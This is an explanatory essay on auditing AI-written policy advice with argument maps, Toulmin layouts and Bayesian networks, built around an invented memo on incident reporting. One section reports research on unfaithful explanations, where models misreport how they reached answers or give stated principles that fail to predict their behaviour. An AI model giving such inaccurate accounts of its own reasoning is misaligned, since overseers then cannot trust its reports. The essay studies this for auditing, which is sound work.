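# Argument maps and cruxes as tools for auditing AI reasoning

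## What is being checked when someone audits an AI's reasoning?

Argument mapping and crux-finding are two methods for examining the reasons behind a conclusion. An argument map is a diagram that links statements to show which ones support or count against others. A crux is an open question whose answer would change the conclusion or a decision based on it. Both methods apply to any written or spoken reasoning. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a lot of advice with reasons attached, and a reader can audit that advice by separating the reasons and checking whether each one holds.

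In an invented example, a government asks a model whether it should require AI developers to report serious incidents, and the model replies with the following short memo. Many serious incidents now go unreported (U). Most developers would comply with a reporting rule (C). The agency would use the reports to get developers to fix the faults (F). Repeat incidents will therefore fall by at least a fifth within three years (B). So the government should adopt the rule.

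### The parts of an argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* defines an argument, in the technical sense, as a collection of statements, some of which a person puts forward as reasons for another. The reasons are the premises, the statement they support is the conclusion, and the step from the premises to the conclusion is the inference. In the memo, U, C and F are premises for the conclusion B, and B is in turn a premise for the model's recommendation. The memo therefore contains two inferences, and either could fail while the other held.

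U, C and F also depend on one another. If developers ignored the rule, the agency would have no reports to act on, so its willingness to act would not support B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls premises like these, which support a conclusion only jointly, "linked", and premises that each lend support independently "convergent".

The second inference depends on an assumption that the model left out. B is a prediction, but "The government should adopt the rule" recommends an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes theoretical arguments, which support a claim about how things are, from practical ones, which justify a course of action. To get from the prediction to the recommendation, a reader has to assume that a fall of a fifth is worth what the rule would cost the developers and the agency. That may be true, but an official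 who disagreed could accept every sentence of the memo except the last and still reject the rule. Logicians call an argument with an unstated assumption an enthymeme. These assumptions deserve an auditor's attention because readers can't question an assumption they haven't noticed.

The quality of an argument is separate from the truth of its conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The teaching notes *Philosophy 112* give an example of bad reasoning from true premises: some ducks are birds, no birds are mammals, therefore no ducks are mammals. The conclusion is also true, but only by accident, because the first premise covers only some ducks and the others could still be mammals.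 The same could happen in the memo. Suppose the agency does nothing with the reports, but developers who fear lawsuits fix their faults anyway and repeat incidents fall by a quarter. B would be true, but the model's argument for it would still be bad because F was false.

The opposite case is more worrying for anyone taking advice. Most arguments about the world are inductive, which means that true premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. If 97% of the Republicans in a town voted for a certain candidate, and Jones is a Republican in that town, it is reasonable to conclude that Jones voted for the candidate, though Jones may be one of the other 3%. New information can also defeat an inductive argument, whereas no added premise can make a valid argument invalid. For example, if the number of AI systems in use will triple in three years, U, C and F in the memo could all be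 true and repeat incidents could still go up. So besides checking the stated premises, someone has to ask what else might be true that would defeat the inference.

People are not especially good at checking reasoning unaided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that outside the laboratory most of us are poor at spotting fallacies, particularly when the argument favours what we already believe or concerns a topic we know little about. Fluent models may make errors even harder to spot. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

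If validity is too strict a standard for a policy memo, one alternative is the philosopher Trudy Govier's criteria for a good argument. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) uses them to score the arguments of language models. The premises must be acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant (they bear on the conclusion) and sufficient (together they give adequate reason to accept it). Sufficiency is the hardest to meet, because it requires relevance, and premises can be both acceptable and relevant without being sufficient. The memo is arguably weakest on this criterion. An official might accept U, C and F and agree that each bears on B, but then notice that they support only a fall of some size, not a fall of "at least a fifth".

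### The argument offered and the process behind it

So far the audit has examined the argument that the model offers. The argument's merits and faults don't depend on who wrote it, so a reader could assess the memo in the same way if a civil servant had drafted it. An auditor might also want to examine how the model actually produced its answer, since the text may misreport that process.

Philosophers have long recognized this distinction in people, who can have a good reason for a belief without holding the belief for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* recounts Keith Lehrer's well-known example of a superstitious lawyer. All the evidence indicates that the lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone believes he also committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and he believes the client is innocent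 of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client is innocent of it. He sees that the reasoning is correct, but the case is so horrible, and the wish to have found the killer of all eight victims so strong, that the reasoning alone could never have convinced him, and he believes in the client's innocence only because of the cards.

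Lehrer thought the reasoning could give the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent. Alvin Goldman replied that a belief fixed solely by the cards is neither knowledge nor justified. A jury doesn't need to settle this. It can check the reasoning step by step, and if the reasoning holds, the client did not commit the eighth murder, regardless of why the lawyer believes it. But the lawyer's reliance on the cards matters to someone thinking of hiring him for a different case, because the cards may be wrong about that one.

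Language models can also give a sound argument for an answer while misreporting how they reached it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an early and fairly small Claude model, as it added 36 and 59. One path computed a rough total while a parallel path worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, in which one carries the 1. That method correctly shows that the sum is 95, but it was not the one the model had used. An account of reasoning is called faithful when it matches what produced the answer, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) collects evidence that models' accounts are often unfaithful.

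Whether an auditor should care about the argument offered or the process that produced it depends on what the audit is for. A minister who must decide whether to believe this memo about this rule can concentrate on the argument. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend roughly this approach for people making decisions, who should evaluate a model's explanations critically as arguments and not read them as accounts of how the model reached its answer. The same paper also contains the warning that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to conflict with that advice. The two positions are compatible if the right approach depends largely on how far the reader can check the premises independently. Officials can look for evidence on U in insurance claims and court records, and on C in how other industries responded to similar rules. If the evidence supports the premises and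 the inferences hold, the memo is worth acting on even if the model wrote it for bad reasons. But where officials have to accept a premise because the model states it, or trust that the model has left out nothing important, the process also matters. A model that settled on its answer first may have picked reasons to fit it, and the memo will not show the considerations it dropped.

Predicting what a model will do in other cases depends on understanding the process that produced its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its behaviour on related questions, as a faithful explanation should. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 considered a vehicle that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that since the numbers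 were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. A moral philosopher could defend the stated principle, but anyone who relied on it to predict the second answer would have been wrong.

That failure was not typical. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of related questions, observers (themselves language models) made 11% to 37% fewer errors overall when they had explanations than when they did not. However, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that every observer predicted wrongly. A model's stated reasons therefore help predict its future behavior, but not consistently.

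The difference would matter to a government that planned to use the same model for fifty more memos. The model might have recommended the reporting rule because the wording of the request showed that the minister already wanted it. Even if the argument from U, C and F passed every check, the government would be mistaken to expect the model to weigh compliance and the agency's capacity next time, and a sceptical minister might have received the opposite advice.

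Auditors rarely see directly how a model reaches its answer. They usually have text, often both the reasoning text, which the model writes step by step before its answer, and the rationale, which is the explanation it then gives the reader. Henselmans and colleagues examined the two separately. They put 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer to nine models, had another model identify the type of argument in each text, and sent back the critical questions that go with that type, such as whether an action would really have the consequences claimed for it. They scored the models' replies, which were better for the reasoning text than for the rationales. For every model they could compare, the rationale used a different type of argument from the reasoning text in at least 20% of the dilemmas.

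Such a mismatch is a sign that the public case is not the one the model worked through beforehand. A match would prove less, because both texts could differ from the underlying computation in the same way. The researchers also could not read the full reasoning text of some models. GPT-5.4's was encrypted, and the companies supplied only summaries for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Why advice on policy needs an audit

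In some fields, a reader can check an AI's answer without auditing most of the reasoning that produced it. Code can be run, for example, and a mathematical proof can be verified. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports a dispute over how much that reasoning matters. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to talk about what models can do than about how they do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants models to reach the right answer for the right reason, so that people can trust them beyond the fields where checking is easy. Bubeck has a strong case in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, and the validity of the proof depends on its steps, regardless of how the model found them.

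Policy advice can't be tested by running it, as code can. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) lists the features that define strategic judgment: uncertainty about the future, delayed feedback, and no objectively correct solution at the moment of choice. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) adds that in diplomacy, sanctions and the use of force, the parties dispute the facts, nobody observes what would have happened under a different decision, and consequences that unfold over months or years are hard to attribute to any single choice.

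The reporting rule has most of these difficulties and one of its own. B concerns a period of three years, and the government must decide now. If it adopts the rule, nobody will see what would have happened over those years without it. If U is true, the government also does not know how many incidents happen today, so it has no reliable baseline for measuring a fall. Once the rule is in force, the recorded number will probably rise because developers have begun to report, so the rule could look like a failure even if it is working well.

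A government could record a model's forecasts over many decisions and compare them with the outcomes to learn how far to trust the model in general, but that would not tell the minister whether this particular memo is good. Pozniak and Sania conclude that, where outcomes are so hard to verify, checks should focus on the intermediate steps and the logic of the decision, with complex tasks broken into parts that people can assess.

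An argument map shows each premise and inference separately, with the unstated assumptions written in, so a reader can question them one at a time. Crux-finding can reduce the effort of checking these parts. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as reducing the argument to the critical sub-questions that lead to the conclusion.

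## How is a piece of advice turned into an argument map?

In an argument map, each statement has its own box, and lines between boxes replace words like "because" and "therefore". Davies, Barnett and van Gelder describe the usual layout, with the main conclusion at the top, the reasons for it underneath, and premises that belong to the same reason in separate boxes within one shaded area. They argue that a badly made map is easier to recognize than bad reasoning in dense prose, which can seem rigorous when it isn't.

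The legal theorist John Henry Wigmore charted legal arguments with numbered premises in the early 20th century, according to the encyclopedia entry *Unstated assumption*, and in 1950 the philosopher Monroe Beardsley proposed a similar system of linked numbers. Numbers save writing, but readers have to keep going back to the text to see what each one stands for. Tim van Gelder and colleagues fixed this with a series of programs, first Reason!Able and later bCisive and Rationale, that let people type and edit full sentences inside the diagram, according to *Argument map*. Reed, Walton and Macagno surveyed the history of argument mapping and traced it from informal logic, argumentation theory and the law of evidence to computer science and AI.

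### Mapping the memo step by step

*Argument map* sets out six steps that the philosopher Maralee Harrell recommends. The mapper lists the author's claims, rewrites them as independent statements, sorts them into premises, intermediate conclusions and a main conclusion, adds any that are missing, puts the statements in boxes, and draws arrows to show support. An official could map the memo on incident reporting in much the same way.

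It helps to start with the conclusion, because nobody can judge the reasons for a claim whose meaning is unclear. Hoffmann and Catrambone (2023), in *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments*, recommend stopping the assessment if the conclusion is too vague to justify. The memo's conclusion is its last sentence, "So the government should adopt the rule". A reader who sees only that sentence in a box can't tell what "the rule" is, so the official writes "The government should require AI developers to report serious incidents". The other claims are U (many serious incidents now go unreported), C (most developers would comply), F (the agency would use the reports to get developers to fix the faults) and B (repeat incidents will fall by at least a fifth within three years).

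Each box should hold a single claim, with no reasoning inside it. Reasoning Lab's *Argument Maps the Rules* (2013) suggests looking for words such as "because" and showing them in the map's structure instead. If the model had written "Most developers would comply because the fines are large", the official would need two boxes and an arrow. Less obviously, F also combines two claims, that the agency would press developers and that developers would then fix the faults. Either could be false while the other was true. An official with separate evidence on the two should split them. Otherwise one box will do, though the map won't show which half is weaker.

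Hoffmann and Catrambone also warn about claims nested inside reports of claims. Suppose the memo included the sentence "The agency's director has promised to act on every report". That sentence would be evidence for F but a separate claim, so an official who confirmed that the director made the promise still wouldn't know whether the agency would keep it.

The next step is to find the missing premises, and two rules of thumb from Reasoning Lab can help. Under the *Rabbit Rule*, every important term in a conclusion must also appear in one of its premises, just as a rabbit must be in the hat before anyone can pull it out. Under the *Holding Hands* rule, a term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion must also appear in another premise.

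The Rabbit Rule exposes a gap in the memo. B contains "at least a fifth" and "within three years", but neither phrase appears in U, C or F. The model needed a premise about size, perhaps that the faults developers would report and fix cause at least a fifth of repeat incidents, and that the fixes would work within three years. The rule also reveals the unstated premise about cost, because "should" appears in the recommendation but not in B.

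Neither rule settles how to word the missing premise. Reasoning Lab's *Using Rabbit* acknowledges that its rule gives clues and the mapper still has to think. The official could supply "The government should adopt any rule that cuts repeat incidents by a fifth". This makes the inference valid, but hardly anyone believes it, because it ignores what the rule would cost. "A fall of a fifth is worth what the rule would cost" is much easier to believe but doesn't quite guarantee the conclusion. The textbook chapter *Arguments IV* calls such reconstruction somewhat speculative and recommends the principle of charity, which means reading an argument in the most reasonable form the text allows. On that principle, the official should choose the second version. Theorists have not agreed on much beyond this. *The Problem of Missing Premises* finds no answer to basic questions, including which arguments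 have missing premises and how to identify them.

Charity carries a risk in an audit. An official who keeps adding sensible premises to a careless memo may end up approving an argument that the official wrote. A simple precaution is to label every supplied premise, as in this map, where the statements at each level work together to support the one above:

- The government should require AI developers to report serious incidents.
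  - B: Repeat incidents will fall by at least a fifth within three years.
    - U: Many serious incidents now go unreported.
    - C: Most developers would comply with a reporting rule.
    - F: The agency would use the reports to get developers to fix the faults.
    - Supplied: The faults that developers would report and fix cause at least a fifth of repeat incidents, and the fixes would work within three years.
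  - Supplied: A fall of that size is worth what the rule would cost.

The last step is to check each link. The official supposes that all the premises directly below a statement are true, then tries to imagine the statement being false anyway. B could still be false with the size premise in place, because the number of AI systems in use might triple. For the recommendation, the official might imagine that random inspections would achieve the same fall for less money. In that case B would be true and the cost acceptable, but the government should choose inspections. The official takes B for granted when checking this upper link, so that doubts about B count only once, at the link below.

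Almost any policy argument will fail this test if the official is imaginative enough, so an imagined situation belongs in the map only if it is likely enough to matter. Rapid growth in the number of AI systems is likely enough to include as an objection, but a meteor strike on the agency is not.

### Reasons that stand alone and premises that don't

U, C, F and the size premise together form one reason for B. Suppose the model had added that the public has a right to know when AI systems fail badly. That claim would support the rule even if the number of repeat incidents never fell, so it would need a separate line to the conclusion.

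*The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (Hitchcock, 2014) gives clear examples of linked and convergent premises. The linked example argues that there is no life on Mars because its atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium, which it would not be if there were life there. The convergent example gives two separate reasons to oppose the death penalty: it violates human rights codes, and it cannot be reversed after a mistake.

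An official who confuses the two structures will misjudge how much damage an objection does. Suppose the official learns that developers would ignore the rule. Because U, C and F are linked, this objection defeats the whole argument they make for B, but a map that showed them as independent reasons would leave two standing. The opposite mistake is to draw the right to know as a co-premise of B. An official who then found that B was false would also throw out the right to know, which doesn't depend on B. ICAR's *Linked Argumentation* draws on the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton to make the same point, that one false premise defeats a linked argument, whereas a critic has to test convergent reasons one by one.

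The leading tests for whether premises are linked or separate fail to sort every case. *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure* (Yu, 2025) discusses an example from the philosopher James Freeman: his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down, therefore he's been swimming. Each premise seems to give some support on its own, but they also seem to work as a pair, and both readings are reasonable. One popular test is to treat one premise as unproven and ask whether the other still gives any support. If it doesn't, the premises count as linked. Yu's counterexample is the argument that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and easier to install. These are two separate reasons, but both are false, so neither gives any support when the other is treated as unproven, and the test wrongly classifies them as linked.

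Hitchcock concludes that there may be no correct answer about which structure a text has. He suggests asking whether each reason is relevant to the conclusion without the others, because the purpose of separating reasons is to evaluate each on its own. Theorists also disagree about how much a second independent reason adds. According to Hitchcock, John Pollock held that a conclusion is only as well supported as its strongest argument, while a formula by Selinger gives two independent arguments of strength 3/4 a combined strength of 7/8.

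### What an objection is aimed at

Some objections give a reason to think a premise is false. If half the firms in another industry ignored a similar rule, that counts against C. Other objections attack the step from the premises to the conclusion. Perhaps the developers who would comply are the careful ones, and the careless minority cause nearly all the repeat incidents. U, C and F could then all be true and still give little reason to believe B. Pollock called this kind of objection an undercutting defeater, or undercut.

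An undercut removes a reason's support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. *Evaluating Arguments Based on Toulmin's Scheme* (Verheij, 2005) gives the example of Harry, who was born in Bermuda and is therefore presumably a British subject. If both his parents were aliens, his birthplace no longer supports that conclusion, but he might be a British subject for some other reason, so the conclusion is neither justified nor defeated. Similarly, if only careful developers would comply, the official has lost a reason to expect a fall of a fifth but has not gained a reason to expect a smaller one. The growth in AI systems is a stronger objection because it weakens the step to B and also gives some reason to expect more incidents.

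If the official draws the point about careful developers as an objection to C, the model could reply with good evidence that most developers would comply, and the objection would seem answered even though nobody had addressed it. The reverse mistake is to record the evidence about the other industry as an objection to the inference. C then stays in the map as an accepted premise, and the official may rely on it elsewhere, for example to estimate how many reports the agency will have to process.

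Adding the missing premises to the map changes where an undercut goes. Once the size premise is included, the point about careful developers becomes a reason to doubt that premise. This is usually an improvement, because the official can see which assumption the objection applies to.

Objections can themselves face objections. In Verheij's example from Dutch tort law, breaking another person's window is unlawful unless an official ordered it, but the act is still unlawful if the official had no authority to give the order. A map can show this as a chain, so that a reader who removes the last objection can see which earlier claims stand again.

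### Toulmin's six roles

In a map of this kind, every statement is a premise, a conclusion or both. Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), thought that categories like these were too few. He took the law as his model. In court, testimony about events, the interpretation of a statute and a claim to exemption affect the verdict in different ways. He wanted a layout for arguments that showed these differences.

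In their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Toulmin's model, Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) present its parts as a speaker's answers to repeated challenges. The speaker makes a claim, such as that Harry is a British subject. The challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", and the speaker gives grounds, which Toulmin called "data", such as Harry's birth in Bermuda. The challenger then asks "How do you get there?", and the speaker gives a warrant, the general rule that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. If the challenger doubts the rule, the speaker offers backing, here the relevant statutes. A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strongly the grounds support the claim, and a rebuttal lists exceptions, such as alien parents.

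The layout describes one inference at a time, so the memo needs two.

| Role | The prediction | The recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Repeat incidents will fall by at least a fifth within three years (B) | The government should require developers to report serious incidents |
| Grounds | U, C and F | B |
| Warrant | Missing. Perhaps: when a regulator learns of faults and gets developers to fix them, repeat incidents fall by at least a fifth within three years | Missing. Perhaps: a government should adopt a rule that prevents this much harm at an acceptable cost |
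| Backing | Missing. Results from reporting rules in other industries might serve | Missing. The government's own standards for new rules might serve |
| Qualifier | Missing. "Probably" would be safer than "will" | Missing. "Presumably" would fit |
| Rebuttal | Missing. For example: unless the number of AI systems grows quickly | Missing. For example: unless inspections would do the same for less |

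The model filled only two of the six roles in each inference. The main advantage of Toulmin's notation for an auditor is that it has a place for backing, qualifiers and exceptions, so their absence is obvious. A box-and-arrow map could hold the same material, but nothing in its notation prompts anyone to look for it. Because the warrant is a general statement, an official who sees that the prediction rests on a rule about regulators and faults can also ask whether that rule held in aviation or medicine.

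The ordinary map has other advantages over Toulmin's layout. Toulmin's layout groups U, C and F as grounds without showing whether they support the claim jointly or separately. It also has a single place for rebuttals, although Verheij distinguishes five things that a rebuttal might attack: the grounds, the claim, the warrant, the link between grounds and claim, or the warrant's application to the case at hand. In a map, a line connects the objection to its target. Toulmin also didn't explain how to evaluate an argument after laying it out, which Verheij's paper tries to do.

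Grounds and warrants can also be hard to tell apart. Toulmin conceded that the same sentence might state a fact in one situation and license an inference in another, and Hitchcock and Verheij mention a report that communication students have great difficulty distinguishing the two. For example, "Regulators who learn of faults usually get them fixed" could be a finding about regulators or a rule for predicting what this one will do.

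But there is a good reason to keep warrants separate from premises. Hitchcock and Verheij list among Toulmin's main points that warrants, the unstated assumptions that connect premises to a conclusion, are better understood as licences to infer than as further premises. If an official insists on making every licence a premise, someone can ask what licenses the step from the enlarged set of premises, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll wrote a famous dialogue about this regress. In practice, a mapper adds only the assumptions that somebody might reasonably dispute.

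### GroundWork

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns the Toulmin model into a data structure that people and a language model can work on together. The program extracts statements from a set of documents and stores them as nodes in a graph. Each node's type is either one of Toulmin's six roles or a "theme" that groups related nodes. Each node also records its source and whether anyone has confirmed, questioned or rejected it. The edges between nodes have types too, which restrict what they can connect. For instance, backing can support only a warrant, while a rebuttal can target a claim, its grounds or a warrant. An edge cannot point to another edge, so users have to direct an undercut at a warrant.

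The extracted graph stays fixed, and users build their own argument in a second graph using 13 operations. They can add a node, link two nodes, or set a piece of evidence aside to see what still supports the claim. The language model can perform only one operation, which records a suggestion, and the suggestion changes nothing until a person accepts it with an operation called PROMOTE. If an official asked for backing for the memo's first warrant, the model might suggest a study of aviation safety, and the official could check that the study existed before accepting it. This only helps if people do check, because someone who accepts every suggestion will end up presenting the model's argument as their own.

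One of the researchers' own demonstrations shows why it is useful to make warrants explicit. It concerns the claim that adding a redesigned cancer drug to an existing therapy helps patients. GroundWork found sixteen pieces of evidence for the claim and four against, but when the user coloured them by source, the map showed that twelve of the sixteen came from four studies in mice. In the clinical trial, 27.7% of patients responded to the combination, compared with 36.0% on the existing therapy alone. The case for the drug depended on the warrant that results in mice carry over to people, which none of the six papers stated. GroundWork therefore marked the warrant as inferred, and the user narrowed the claim to mice.

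The researchers also showed the system to four professionals: a data analyst at a consultancy, a start-up executive, a practising attorney and an immunologist. All four recognised the kinds of reasoning it represents. The immunologist said that basically every argument in a scientific paper follows the model. The executive took backing to mean a personal store of knowledge and grounds to mean a new stimulus such as a conversation, which is not quite how Toulmin used the terms. The attorney pointed out that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs any number of lower-court rulings, and a link that records only "supports" doesn't capture this. The analyst worried about losing control, because sorting through the documents also helped her or him learn what was in them.

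Comments like these are good evidence that a statement's role in an argument is separate from the weight it deserves, but not that GroundWork improves anyone's reasoning. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and gave each a guided tour of about an hour. Nobody used the system on their own work, and the study didn't compare it with a chatbot or a plain document. The study also didn't establish how accurately a model extracts arguments.

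### Arguments that are hard to map

An argument map works best when each box contains a claim the author makes about the world and the reader can judge each inference separately. Some good arguments don't fit this pattern.

A reductio ad absurdum starts from an assumption that the author rejects. For example, suppose developers already reported every serious incident. Then the agency would know about all of them. But insurers have paid for serious incidents that the agency never heard of, so developers don't report everything. If the official puts the opening assumption in a box as a premise, the map shows the author asserting what the argument is meant to refute. The usual remedy is to rewrite the assumption as a conditional, "If developers reported every serious incident, the agency would know about all of them", and add the premise that the agency doesn't know about all of them. This works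 well here, but in a long reductio that uses the assumption several times, the conditional may be much less obvious than the steps it replaces.

An argument equivocates when it uses the same term in different senses. If "serious incident" includes near misses, U is plausible, because developers have little reason to report them. If it covers only failures that hurt someone, U may be false, since many of those reach the press. The government presumably cares about B in the second sense, so the argument looks good only because the term changes meaning between U and B. An official can add the premise "'Incident' means the same in U and B" and object to that, but readers must then compare the wording of several boxes to judge the objection. Drawing a separate map for each meaning shows that the argument fails either way, but neither map shows that ambiguity was the problem.

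A critic might also use a logical analogy, such as the argument that the government should make restaurants report burnt meals because many go unreported, most restaurants would comply, an agency would get them to fix their ovens, and burnt meals would fall by a fifth. Hardly anyone would accept that argument, and the memo's reasoning has the same form, so something must be wrong with the memo's reasoning too. To draw this objection, the official needs a second map for the restaurant argument and a third argument about how the first two compare. The analogy also doesn't identify the faulty step, though in this case it is easy to guess that the problem is the model's failure to show that the benefit was worth the cost.

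Mathematical arguments are hard to map because their symbols need definitions. Let *p* be the share of repeat incidents that come from faults developers would report, and *q* the share of those incidents that fixes would prevent. If nothing else changes, repeat incidents fall by *p* × *q*. With *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.4, the fall is 24%, which is more than a fifth. Each step could have its own box, but readers can't understand "The fall is *p* × *q*" until they have seen the definitions, so they have to read the boxes in order. Geometrical proofs often depend on a picture as well. For such arguments, ordinary text with equations is usually clearer than a map.

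### Why two good maps can differ

Even an argument that suits the notation can have more than one defensible map. Hoffmann, who has assessed thousands of student maps, reports with Catrambone that even excellent journalism and scientific writing often allow significantly different maps once the structure is at all complex. The memo is only five sentences long, but two careful officials could still disagree about whether to split F, how to word the cost premise, and whether a doubt about careless developers belongs on a premise or an inference. The model could write the memo without resolving these questions, so the text leaves them open.

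Some maps are still better than others. Hoffmann and Catrambone discuss Nicholas Stern's argument that the benefits of strong, early action on climate change far outweigh the economic costs of not acting. Whatever someone thinks of Stern's values or figures, the premises are sufficient only if they cover both acting and not acting. When two trained coders applied criteria of this kind to students' maps, their agreement ranged from good to very good. Similarly, officials can word the memo's cost premise in different ways, but a map without one is incomplete.

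If the stakes justify the effort, two officials can map the memo separately and compare the results. The memo is probably ambiguous where the maps differ, and the officials can ask the model to clarify those passages. Its answer may be a new argument rather than a record of the original, so they would need to map that too.

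## How are probabilities attached to an argument?

An argument map shows that C and F support B, but not how likely any of them is. Suppose the minister will adopt the reporting rule only if B is more likely than not. The official then also needs a number for B. Some programs score each box in an argument graph by a fixed rule, based on what supports and attacks it. A Bayesian network calculates an actual probability for the conclusion from the probabilities someone has assigned to the premises and to the steps from them to the conclusion.

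### A network for the memo

*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) defines a Bayesian network as a graph whose nodes represent uncertain variables and whose arrows represent direct probabilistic dependence. No path along the arrows returns to the node where it began. A node at the tail of an arrow is a parent of the node at its head, so in the memo C and F are parents of B. To keep the example small, the official treats U as settled and leaves it out.

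A node without parents needs a single probability, while a node with parents needs a conditional probability table, which gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values. Suppose the official puts C at 0.8 and F at 0.7 and considers them independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. Each premise can be true or false, so there are four cases.

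| Case | Probability of the case | Probability of B in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and F both hold | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.476 |
| Only C holds | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.048 |
| Only F holds | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.042 |
| Neither holds | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

The third column is the conditional probability table for B. By the law of total probability, the products in the last column add up to the probability of B, which is 0.569. Since this is above 0.5, the minister adopts the rule.

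The numbers in the table also show that C and F are linked premises. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of causes that work separately: traffic alone delays a journey 90% of the time, and rain alone 60% of the time. When both occur, the chance of avoiding a delay is 10% × 40% = 4%, so the chance of a delay is 96%. If C and F worked separately in this way, B's probability would be little more than 0.4 when both held. The official put it at 0.85 because reports and an agency that acts on them achieve far more together than either does alone.

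### The dispute over multiplying premises

A quicker method is to multiply the probabilities along the memo's chain of reasoning. The probabilities that developers comply (0.8), that the agency acts (0.7) and that incidents then fall (0.85) multiply to 0.476. On that figure the minister rejects the rule, so the recommendation is reversed even though the premises and their probabilities are the same as before.

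The multiplication correctly gives the probability that C, F and B are all true, which is the first row of the table, but B could also come true in the other three cases. For example, developers might report faults to an idle agency and then fix them anyway for fear of lawsuits. These three cases add 0.093 to the probability of B. The product along a single chain is therefore a minimum for the probability of the conclusion, and treating it as the final figure assumes that the conclusion can't come true in any other case.

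In 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplied together, these come to less than 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six, which on Silver's numbers left him a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him about 75%. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his first objection, which is that the forecaster has to multiply conditional probabilities. The number for stage five should be the chance of passing it given that Trump has passed the first four, and in that case he is clearly a stronger candidate than he seemed at the start.

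The same objection can apply to the memo. C and F might well tend to hold together, because a well-funded agency would be better at making developers comply and at following up their reports. Suppose both hold with probability 0.66 instead of 0.56, while C on its own stays at 0.8 and F at 0.7. The probability is then 0.14 that only C holds, 0.04 that only F holds, and 0.16 that neither does. The sum becomes 0.561 + 0.028 + 0.012 + 0.008, or 0.609. Given C, the probability of F is now 0.66 / 0.8 = 0.825, so the single chain comes to 0.8 × 0.825 × 0.85, or 0.561. Even the chain alone is now above 0.5, so an official who multiplied by 0.7 would have been wrong about the chain as well as about B.

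Dependence between the premises raises the probability of B because B mostly needs both. When either of two reasons would be enough, dependence between them lowers the probability of the conclusion. For example, two backup generators that tend to fail together are less likely to keep the lights on than two that fail independently.

The Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy* also quotes Yudkowsky's argument about people who have learned to distrust their own confidence. If they won't give any stage a probability that sounds overconfident, adding stages is enough to drive their total down. For example, if ten stages each have a true probability of 0.98, the chance of passing them all is 82%, but a forecaster who never goes above 0.9 for any stage will estimate at most 35%.

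Multiplying the probabilities is still right when a conclusion needs every step, and people who forget this make the opposite mistake of overestimating the conclusion. An official who sees 0.8, 0.7 and 0.85 might assume the conclusion is roughly that likely too, although the product is less than a half. Recent models rarely make the crudest version of this error, which is to rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in the 50 English items of *OptimismBench* (2026), and the worst model in the comparison, Mistral Large, did so in 10%.

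Critics of multiplication can also go too far in looking for other routes to a conclusion. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a long list of alternatives can inflate a probability just as a long list of stages can shrink one. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give a combined probability of 18%. If the forecaster rounds each chance up to 10%, because 10% still sounds low, the combined probability is 65%.

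The dispute in the memo depends on two entries in the table, the 0.2 for C alone and the 0.3 for F alone. If partial success were no better than complete failure, both would be 0.05, the probability of B would be 0.498, and the minister would reject the rule. The official therefore has to do more than say that other routes exist. Someone has to describe each route, as with the fear of lawsuits, and give a reason to think it would cut incidents by a fifth.

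### What the numbers add and what they hide

Unlike a map, a network can express how strongly each premise supports the conclusion and whether the premises tend to be true together. It can also update the probability of a premise once we learn whether the conclusion is true. If the government adopts the rule and repeat incidents fall by a fifth, the probability that the agency acted on the reports rises from 0.7 to 0.91. If incidents don't fall that far, the probability drops to 0.42.

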